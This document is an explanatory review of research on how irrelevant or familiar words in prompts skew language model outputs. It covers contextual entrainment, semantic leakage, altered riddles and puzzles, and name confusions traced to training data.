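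Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, to find out which had learned the phrase. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

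This is good evidence that the later models had memorized the phrase, but it isn't a lexical collision, because the task was to complete a snippet and the phrase was the true continuation in the badly scanned text. It would be a collision if someone asked a model to describe how a steel sample was examined, and the words "electron microscopy" in the request led the model to write "vegetative electron microscopy".

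The published papers can't show whether this happens, because a translation error or copying from another paper can produce the phrase without a language model. Researchers could test it by asking a model for many such descriptions, using "scanning electron microscopy" in half of the requests and its abbreviation, "SEM", in the other half, and keeping the requests otherwise the same.

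## Do irrelevant words in a prompt change the answer?

Irrelevant words can change a model's output in two ways that are easy to mistake for lexical collisions. In contextual entrainment, any token already in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, whatever it means. In semantic leakage, the output shifts towards ideas related to an irrelevant word, often without repeating the word.

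### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named contextual entrainment and measured it with simple factual questions. They put a short context before each question and tracked one word from it. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?", the contexts looked like this:

| Type of context | Example | Tracked word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
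| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, every type of context raised the tracked word's logit and probability. The probability usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

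Induction heads, which copy only after a token repeats, don't fully explain this effect. "Promotion" becomes more likely even though the question repeats nothing from the text before it. Some entrainment helps a model predict text, since ordinary writing often reuses words. A related context can also make a question clearer. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when a sentence about Russia's main language came first.

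A related context can make the tracked word much more likely, but often not enough to change the answer. On questions about capital cities, it raised the tracked word's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 37.5. The right answer stayed in first place, but its average lead over the tracked word shrank from 10.76 to 7.69 logits, or from about 47,000 times as likely to about 2,200 times.

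To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They trained the switches so that the model would favor the right answer over the tracked word with as few heads turned off as possible. This picked out 36 heads for capital cities and different sets of 30 to 110 heads for other kinds of fact.

With the 36 heads switched off, the tracked word had an average rank of 1,290 after a related context, close to its rank without any context. In one example, the context stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. Switching off the heads moved Berlin from second to 53rd and Moscow from fourth to 68th. Berlin wasn't in the prompt, so these heads seem to do more than copy words from it. Switching them off lowered the model's scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation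 by at most about 3 percentage points.

### Whole sentences

A model rarely answers with a single token, so Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on complete sentences. They calculated how likely a model is to answer a question by repeating the context, with and without the context in the prompt:

E = (1/n) Σ log p(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − (1/n) Σ log p(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

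Here, c is the context sentence, n its number of tokens, cᵢ its i-th token, and q the question. For example, if q asks which country Tokyo is in and c is "Paris is part of France", E is the average rise in the log-probability of that sentence's tokens as a reply. Across six models, E averaged 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as likely. These increases multiply, so a six-token sentence becomes about 180,000 times as likely, although its initial probability is tiny.

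Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. A true but irrelevant sentence like the one about Paris lowered average accuracy from 74% to 56%. The three base models lost about 32 points on average, while their instruction-tuned versions lost about 4. A false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered average accuracy to 47%, but a model could reasonably answer based on the prompt there.

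Irrelevant sentences also affected the opinions models gave. Liu and Chu asked the models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Models that had given an opposing answer stayed on that side only 55% of the time after reading a supportive opinion on a different question. When the added text was their own earlier answer, they stayed on that side only 79% of the time, so the content of the opinion did not cause all of the change.

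Liu and Chu trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 kinds of fact, then looked for heads that at least half of the sets had turned off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model. Switching them off reduced E from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy with an irrelevant sentence rose from 61% to 65%, and accuracy without one fell by about 2 points.

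### Semantic leakage

After "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each with a control prompt that leaves out the irrelevant concept, in this case "He works as a". They then compared the two outputs with the concept:

- If the output of the test prompt is closer in meaning to "yellow" than the output of the control prompt, the pair scores 1.
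- If it is further away, the pair scores 0.
- If the two are equally close, the pair scores 0.5.

The leak rate is the average score, as a percentage. The researchers judged closeness with embedding models, which represent texts by their meaning. Without leakage, each output should be closer about half the time, so the leak rate should be 50%.

If a share x of the pairs always leak and the rest split evenly, the leak rate is x + (1 − x)/2. A leak rate of 75% would then mean that half of the pairs always leak, not three-quarters. The score also ignores the size of the difference, so a tiny shift counts as much as the school bus example.

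All 13 models leaked. The table gives their leak rates according to BERTScore, one of three measures of similarity in the study:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 70.8% |
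| GPT-4o | not tested | 76.9% |

The other two measures ranged from 61.2% to 71.7% and from 72.8% to 85.5%. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged a sample of the outputs. Their judgments gave a leak rate of 66.7% for the tuned Llama 3 70B, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures, so the automatic figures may be somewhat too high.

Instruction tuning increased leakage in the Llama models but made the models in Liu and Chu's experiment much less sensitive to irrelevant sentences, which is one reason to treat the two effects separately. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning may reward leaking answers because they are more specific and seem more informative, but they did not test this.

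Leakage also affects longer writing. GPT-4o gave a story about a child named Coral a seaside setting, with shells and dolphins. It also suggested blueberry pancakes to someone who wanted to use a blue pan.

### Stories with a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether models can keep a word out of their writing when told to. They gave each model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. The same model then read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that had been written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

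| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word, but Sonnet's story for "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument and a bow. Opus named the exact word within 20 guesses for 14 of 30 stories.

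A score well below 50% also shows that the word affected the story, because the reader picked the wrong story more often than chance would explain. For example, when told to avoid every association with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at more than 90 miles an hour. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models told to suppress a concept mostly avoided naming it, but their outputs stayed closer to it in meaning than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it.

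The secret word did not leak into short jokes at all. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so the secret had nothing to influence. In a story, the model has to choose a setting, characters and events, and even a weak association can tip a choice between equally good options. However, these prompts contained little besides the secret and the request for a story, so a single word in a long document would probably have less influence.

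### Do larger models do this more?

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the entrainment experiment on two older families of models. They found that the boost to the tracked word follows a power law, a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of weights. For random words in the Cerebras-GPT family, b is about 0.22, so doubling the model's size increases the boost by about 16%. For false statements, which directly contradicted the right answer in this experiment, b is about −0.33, so doubling the size reduces the boost by about 20%.

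The table compares the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, with 111 million weights, and the largest, with 13 billion. The boost is the rise in the tracked word's logit, and the lead is how far the right answer's logit remains above the tracked word's.

| Context | Boost, smallest | Boost, largest | Lead, smallest | Lead, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |
| Irrelevant statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
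| Related statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |

In this model family, a random word in the prompt gets a bigger boost to its score in larger models, but the right answer's lead over it grows more. Relative to the right answer, the random word is about 15 times less likely in the largest model than in the smallest. Larger models are therefore less likely to give the random word as their answer, although Kukreja and colleagues conclude that they are worse at ignoring arbitrary words.

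Liu and Chu found that whole-sentence entrainment mostly declines as models get larger. In the Qwen3 family, E fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion weights to 3.35 at 32 billion when the context was an opinion. When the context was a false statement, E rose slightly, the opposite of the result for single words.

Results on semantic leakage conflict as well. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models on the original 109 prompts. Measured by BERTScore, the leak rate was 69% at 0.5 billion weights, 75% at 1.5 billion, 83% at 3 billion and 75% at 7 billion. The peak at 3 billion came mostly from the model repeating the prompt, as when it made the candles on a cake with "tangerine orange" icing "tangerine orange" too. The leak rate can't distinguish this repetition from an association with a different word.

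Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found the reverse trend in base Llama models. The leak rate on their hand-written prompts fell from 83% at 1 billion weights to 69% at 8 billion. In Qwen models, the rate stayed high at all sizes. They also studied whether the emotional tone of an irrelevant sentence carries over into the output. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information did not consistently prevent this.

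In the secret-word study, leakage rose sharply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no leakage, but one with 70 billion reached 84%. Gemma 3 rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion.

These results don't support a general rule. A small model may leak less because it uses the prompt less. Smilga's smallest model, for example, wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. In larger models, the trend depends on the task and the model family. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

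### Is leakage just reasonable inference?

People usually mention things for a reason. If someone writes that a man likes koalas and then asks for his favorite food, the koalas are the only clue, so a reader may assume they matter. On this view, "eucalyptus leaves" is a sensible guess about what the writer wants. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether leakage is surprising, and Smilga points out that leakage can make writing more varied and coherent.

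Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested one version of this objection in October 2026. If a model leaks because it is building up a picture of one person, leakage should disappear when the concept belongs to someone else. They wrote 246 prompts, each in three forms:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Same person, pronoun | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
| Same person, name | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
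| Different person | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

All nine models had leak rates well above 50% even when the concept and the question were about different people. Four of them had higher leak rates in this case than when both were about the same person.

In a second experiment, models had to name the likely gender of an unnamed person. Direct prompts stated, for example, that the person had shopped at a cosmetics store, while indirect prompts stated only that the person had walked past one. For concepts associated with women, the indirect prompts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 concepts, the indirect prompts shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct ones did. In the base models' next-word probabilities, the figure was 81%.

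These experiments show that leakage doesn't require a model to connect the concept with the person in the question. They don't rule out the broader objection that, in a prompt of only two sentences, a reader might still expect koalas to have something to do with Michael's food, perhaps because the text is a story or a joke about animals. The control prompts in the first experiment had no opening sentence, so they don't separate the effect of mentioning koalas from the effect of introducing animals as a topic. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts short to isolate one concept, and they leave long documents to future work.

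The objection is weaker when the prompt rules out the connection or the question has a right answer. A model told not to hint at "violin" has no good reason to describe one, and a sentence about Paris doesn't justify a wrong answer about Tokyo. But for open-ended sentences such as the one about koalas, whether the result is an error depends on what the writer wanted.

### Why neither effect proves a lexical collision

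If an answer about mangoes includes the irrelevant word "Promotion", the model has only copied it from the prompt. In a lexical collision, the answer would also include something associated with "Promotion" elsewhere, such as the plot of a film with that title.

Semantic leakage brings in content from the model's weights, but the standard control can't show whether meaning or spelling caused it, as in the koala example. The leak rate could also miss a real collision. A lecture on the conjunction fallacy has little to do with the meaning of "Linda", so an embedding model might not score it as closer to the name than an ordinary summary.

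The two effects can occur together, which makes a single output harder to explain. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) found in *Patterns of Priming in Production* that when models copied the sentence structure of a prompt, their completions also shared more of its words and meaning.

The leakage prompts closest to lexical collisions use names that are also ordinary words. A Qwen model in Smilga's study gave white as the favorite color of a student named Ivory, whose only connection to the color is a name spelled like the material. Smilga tested 60 prompts with color-related names or phrases, such as "rose-colored glasses", and the average leak rate was 64% to 67%, depending on the measure. She did not report a separate rate for names.

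Even there, the prompt asked for a color and white is a color, so it's hard to call the answer off-task. Asking a model to summarize a complaint from a customer named Coral would be a better test. If the summary mentioned reefs, but not when the customer's name was changed to Susan, that would be a lexical collision.

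## Why do models answer the famous version of a changed question?

When someone changes the condition that decides a well-known puzzle, models often give the answer to the original. Most of the wording still matches text they have memorized, and a few changed words may not outweigh that match. Nearly every model tested in 2025 and early 2026 made this mistake, though some made it far less often than others.

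### A trolley problem with nobody to save

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. The standard discussion weighs five lives against one.

cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, an online collection of altered puzzles, changes one detail: the five people are already dead. The person on the other track is alive, so pulling the lever kills someone and saves nobody. A model could respond in three ways:

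- It leaves the lever alone because the five are dead, which is correct.
- It pulls the lever because one death is better than five, which answers the original problem.
- It leaves the lever alone but adds a discussion of whether it is right to sacrifice one person for many. The choice is correct, but the discussion belongs to the original.

The second and third replies fit the definition of a lexical collision, and a test that scores only the final choice would miss the third. But the match is much larger than in the bank complaint, because the prompt and the memorized puzzle share their subject and almost every word.

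A control for this case would keep the logic and change the words. For example, a truck with failed brakes is rolling towards five coffins outside a funeral home, and the driver could swerve into a cyclist. If a model answers the truck question correctly but not the trolley question, the familiar version is causing the error.

The same collection includes altered versions of the Linda puzzle. In one, the description already says that Linda is active in the feminist movement. "Bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" are then equally probable, so the memorized answer that "bank teller" is more probable is wrong.

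### Thirty riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed each one so that it had a plain answer. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night, and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is named Sunday. In the changed version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

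The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults three original riddles and three changed ones.

The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the changed ones. People showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% correct on the originals and 80.5% on the changed ones.

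The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorized by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. The second column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Model | Riddles recited | Original riddles correct | Changed riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
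| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The comparison with humans is less direct because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining people were seeing the riddles for the first time, while the models had memorized many of them. People who know a riddle by heart might make the same mistake as the models. cpldcpu points to the Einstellung effect, in which people who recognize a familiar kind of problem apply a practiced routine even when it doesn't fit.

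Some of the changed riddles are also strange questions. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board and asks how that is possible. Nothing about it is puzzling, so a reader might suspect a trick, but most people still gave plain answers to the changed riddles.

### Memorization helps with one version and hurts with the other

Fascendini and colleagues then compared how well a model recited a riddle with how well it answered the original and changed versions. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When recall rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, these odds were multiplied by 1.43 (the odds ratio) for the originals and by 0.76 for the changed riddles.

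Suppose a model with average recall has an 80% chance of solving an original question. Its odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.43 gives about 5.7 to 1, or an 85% chance. If it has a 50% chance of solving the changed version, its odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 0.76 lowers its chance to about 43%.

The best evidence for retrieval is that good recall of the original riddle goes with better answers to it but worse answers to the changed version. A stored answer would help with the original and interfere with the changed riddle. If good recall were only a sign of a stronger model or an easier riddle, it should go with better answers to both versions.

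The result is still a correlation, because nobody controlled how well the models had memorized each riddle. Famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in ways that make their changed versions harder. Comparing models trained with and without the original riddle would be a stronger test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of riddles, but their scores on the changed versions differed by 51 points. Something other than memorization must also influence whether a model uses a stored answer that no longer fits, but the study doesn't identify it.

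The study also doesn't show how many wrong answers came from the original riddle. In 90.8% of the errors on changed riddles, the model had looked for a trick, but this includes tricks it made up. A model may have learned to treat riddle-like questions in general as trick questions, which could cause these errors without any particular memorized answer. Fascendini and colleagues say they have not yet found which features of the wording cause the effect.

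### RoR-Bench and Unpuzzles

Two studies from 2025 had already found large drops. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark for which they had people collect simple problems and alter them as little as possible. Each altered problem had to require a completely different solution, so people could not change only the numbers. One original problem asks when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

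On 158 pairs of original and altered text problems, accuracy was an average of 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 86% to 23%, and OpenAI's o1 from 86% to 30%. Both models reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, which doesn't, scored similarly on the altered problems, at 27%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally badly with and without its thinking mode.

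In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) present Unpuzzles, a dataset of 97 well-known hard puzzles, each paired with a changed version whose answer should be obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

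They can't all end up the same color. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For only one color to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so the difference between them must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3.

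The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon.

GPT-4o answered 75% of the originals correctly but only 20% of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 63%, and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, from 88% to 74%.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions and marked any that contained material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. This count is a closer measure of lexical collisions than accuracy is, because it can include solutions that have off-task content but a correct final answer. They found such material in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it used the remainder argument from the original proof and never gave the simple pairing. In 22 of o1's wrong solutions,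 it reproduced the original solution almost exactly.

### Is the familiar wording to blame?

Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the easy puzzles to separate the familiar wording from the logic. In the reworded chameleon puzzle, fans of three football clubs switch allegiance when they meet. The table gives the percentage correct for the same 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
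|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better when the puzzle no longer resembled the original, so resemblance caused part of the failure. But rewording recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. The reworded puzzles might still have been recognizable, or o1 might have made mistakes unrelated to the resemblance.

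Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, ran the reverse test, changing a puzzle's words but keeping its solution the same. They used the famous "Einstein" logic puzzle, in which clues determine where items such as pets and drinks go in a five-by-five grid. GPT-4o filled in the original grid almost perfectly, but when the researchers replaced all five categories of items with new ones, its accuracy fell close to the 20% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 stayed accurate with two categories replaced but not with more.

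Word-for-word recall doesn't explain all the results. On the similar "Zebra" puzzle, most models did better with rephrased clues than with the text found online. The names of the items may therefore matter more than the exact sentences around them.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) offers some evidence against recall. The researchers removed clues from public logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the original one. If models were recalling the original solution, they should have favored it. But when two models agreed on an answer, it was the original solution 32% to 37% of the time, less than the 42% expected if they had chosen at random. The models may not have seen these puzzles in training, in which case they had no solution to recall.

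### From Linda to Bob

Replacing one name would be a more precise test, and *A Peek into Token Bias* seems to describe one. The researchers gave models 500 new problems about the conjunction fallacy, each preceded by a worked example that was either the Linda puzzle or a version about a man named Bob.

| Model | Correct only with the Linda example | Correct only with the Bob example |
|---|---|---|
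| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 64 | 22 |

The Linda example helped far more in every case except GPT-4o's direct answers, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But the appendix shows that the two examples differ in much more than the name. Bob is a 29-year-old environmentalist who works for a renewable energy company, and his two options appear in the opposite order, with the correct one second.

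The order matters because most of the test problems, as the paper describes them, put the correct option first. A model that copied the answer's position from the example would have done better with the Linda example for that reason alone. The experiment therefore shows that a famous example can help more than an unfamiliar one, but not that the name "Linda" was responsible.

Another test in the same paper is closer to a matched control. In one condition, the researchers took a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses in as few races as possible and changed only the animal, for instance to bunnies. GPT-4 and Claude solved the changed version significantly less often, although the kind of animal doesn't affect the answer.

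### Stock answers to nonsense questions

A familiar sentence pattern can also affect the answer, even when the words are different. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has its parts of speech in the same order as "Where is Paris located?"

To study this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the words within the pattern or put the pair into a pattern from another subject. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model gave the paired answer.

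| Words in the question | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the stock answer almost as often when the key words were replaced with words of opposite meaning. It also gave far fewer correct answers when a sensible question followed a pattern typical of another subject, so it wasn't relying only on a link between "Paris" and "France". But random words usually prevented the stock answer, so the "Quickly sit" example is unusual.

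These errors are related to lexical collisions but fall outside the definition, because a sequence of parts of speech isn't a surface form. They could still help explain the riddle results. A question that ends in "What am I?" may lead a model to look for a trick even if it has never seen that riddle. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the strong pattern in their training data was artificial.

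### Could the model be correcting a typo?

People often mistype questions, so a model might reasonably treat a puzzle that nearly matches a famous one as a mistyped version of it. For example, asking when the two cars will meet makes little sense if they are driving apart, so a helpful reader might conclude that the writer chose the wrong word.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models were deliberately correcting supposed typos by telling them that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. The average drop in score from the original problems to the altered ones shrank from 52 points to 47. The instruction helped o1 more than most, raising its score on altered problems from 30% to 41%. It also made some models too strict about ordinary questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals, for example, fell from 82% to 44%. Deliberate correction of typos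 therefore explains at most a small part of the drop, unless the models ignored the instruction.

The other studies can't rule out typo correction as easily. A model can correct a changed puzzle back to the original only if it knows the original, so typo correction and unwanted recall both predict that models will do worst on changed versions of riddles they have memorized, and that rewording an easy puzzle will help.

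The text of the replies is more informative, because a model that treated the change as a mistake could point it out before answering the famous version. Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original solution without mentioning any difference. Researchers could also ask a model to repeat the changed condition before it answers. If it repeats "five dead people" and then talks about saving five lives, it has read the change but failed to use it.

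A related defense is that looking for a trick is sensible when almost every riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be statistically reasonable, but reply that the model still hasn't checked whether the question it was asked needs a trick.

### How newer models do

Some models now handle these changes well. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to changed riddles, compared with about 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues reworded, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals. By early 2025, cpldcpu had also noticed steady improvement, especially in models that reason before answering.

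It isn't clear how much the reasoning itself helps. Reasoning models did relatively well on Unpuzzles but not on RoR-Bench, and Fascendini and colleagues turned thinking off. Results on other trick questions suggest that current models with thinking might do much better. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus with thinking answered 87% of the "default assumption hijack" questions correctly, compared with 7% for the older and smaller GPT-4o Mini. Those questions are not altered versions of famous puzzles, though, and no scores on altered puzzles appear to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026.

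### Rules for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do more than repeat familiar patterns. They gave models the rules of invented languages but no examples of correct output. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns should fail at this task, because the right output looks unlike its training data.

One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. Each model wrote 50 stories in each of three conditions. The table shows the share of letter pairs in a typical story that were on the list of rare pairs.

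| Condition | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story, no list in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| List in the prompt, but write ordinary English | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| List in the prompt, write in a language built from it | 57% | 71% | 63% |

The second and third prompts contained the same rare pairs, so copying can't explain the difference. The small rise in the second row resembles contextual entrainment, but the instruction had a much larger effect. A base Llama model hardly used the pairs in any condition.

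In another experiment, models had to translate sentences using several invented rules at once. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, even in a version where the prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. The researchers searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the translations.

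These results show that some models can follow a new rule when familiar patterns point elsewhere. Zimmerman and colleagues present them only as proof that such abstraction exists, and say that surface patterns still strongly constrain what models write. The tasks also lack the main difficulty of an altered riddle, which is that the famous answer is stored in the model's weights. With an invented language, the model only has to overcome its general habits of English.

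## What happens when two people or things share a name?

When two people share a name, a model can attribute facts about one, usually the better-documented one, to the other. Names produce the clearest lexical collisions. A question about a person often contains little besides the name, so the model retrieves what it has stored mainly through the name. Most names also reveal almost nothing about the person, so related meaning can't explain the mix-up as easily as it explains why a model associates koalas with eucalyptus.

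### Why the better-known person dominates

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 passages about people named Dan Mercer, 990 about a singer and 10 about a plumber. If a prompt contains only the name, the odds are 99 to 1 that it refers to the singer, so the model makes the fewest errors by predicting words that fit him.

Other words can change these odds. If the prompt mentions a van, and vans are 20 times as common in passages about the plumber as in passages about the singer, the odds fall to 99 to 20. The singer is still the better guess, with a probability of about 83%. A second, independent clue of the same strength brings the odds to 99 to 400, which gives the plumber a probability of about 80%.

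Guessing the singer is reasonable when the prompt gives only the name, but it is an error when the prompt makes clear that someone else is meant. GPT-4 made this error when it answered "Presley" for Elvis Perkins, whom the prompt described as an actor's son.

### Tracing an error to part of the prompt

Sun and colleagues measure how strongly part of a prompt is tied to part of an output:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output) ]

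Here, s is a subsequence of the prompt and o is a subsequence of the output. If "Presley" appears in 0.01% of all outputs but in 2% of those whose prompt contains "Elvis", the ratio is 200 and Ψ is about 5.3. A value of zero means that s makes no difference to how likely o is.

If the associations act independently, they add up. The log-probability of o is then its usual log-probability plus the Ψ of every subsequence in the prompt. In the paper's example of the successful singer born in New York, the model has begun his name with the token "El". It continues with "ton John", although the right answer is Elvis Crespo. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

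| | "ton John" | "vis Crespo" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Effect of "successful singer" and "El" | × 200 | × 10 |
| Effect of "born in New York" | × 1 | × 8 |
| Resulting probability | 20% | 8% |

The birthplace favors the right man, but not strongly enough. The independence assumption fits names poorly, though, because "Elvis" and "Crespo" together identify a person as neither does alone. The formula can give the full name its own Ψ, but that value won't be independent of the values for "Elvis" and "Crespo".

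Sun and colleagues also explain why rare associations stay weak. For a simplified form of attention, they derived an upper limit on how much training adjusts each association. The limit is proportional to how often the subsequence occurs times the gap between the model's average prediction and the actual frequency in the data. If "Dan Mercer" occurs 100 times as often as "Dan Mercer" with "plumber", and the gap is the same for both, the limit is 100 times as large for the name alone.

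To find which part of a prompt causes a false statement, their method works as follows:

1. It replaces random tokens in the prompt with others that have similar embeddings, such as "Robert" for "Raymond". This produces 512 varied prompts.
2. It measures how strongly each original token is associated with the false statement across these prompts.
3. It keeps the 20 best candidates, adds one more token from the original prompt to each, and measures again.
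4. It repeats this until the subsequences reach a set length or stop improving.

The researchers then placed each subsequence in new text, which was either random tokens or written by other models. When the subsequences were half as long as the original prompts, they triggered the false statement 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B. For the best older method, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%.

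One of the traced errors involves a paper's web address rather than a person's name. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the address and asked for a summary, it described a different paper, the one that introduced the Adam training method. Pieces of the address triggered the error, and GPT-4o still named Adam when those pieces followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. On that website, a paper's number starts with the year and month, and both papers appeared in late 2014, so their addresses begin alike. This looks like a lexical collision between two identifiers, with the much more famous paper replacing the other.

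Sun and colleagues also checked whether such associations match the training data. They used OLMo, whose public data contains about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger produced that output in OLMo. The trigger and output could be far apart in a long document, so some matches may be chance, but the correlation is good evidence that the associations come from training.

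### Knowledge overshadowing

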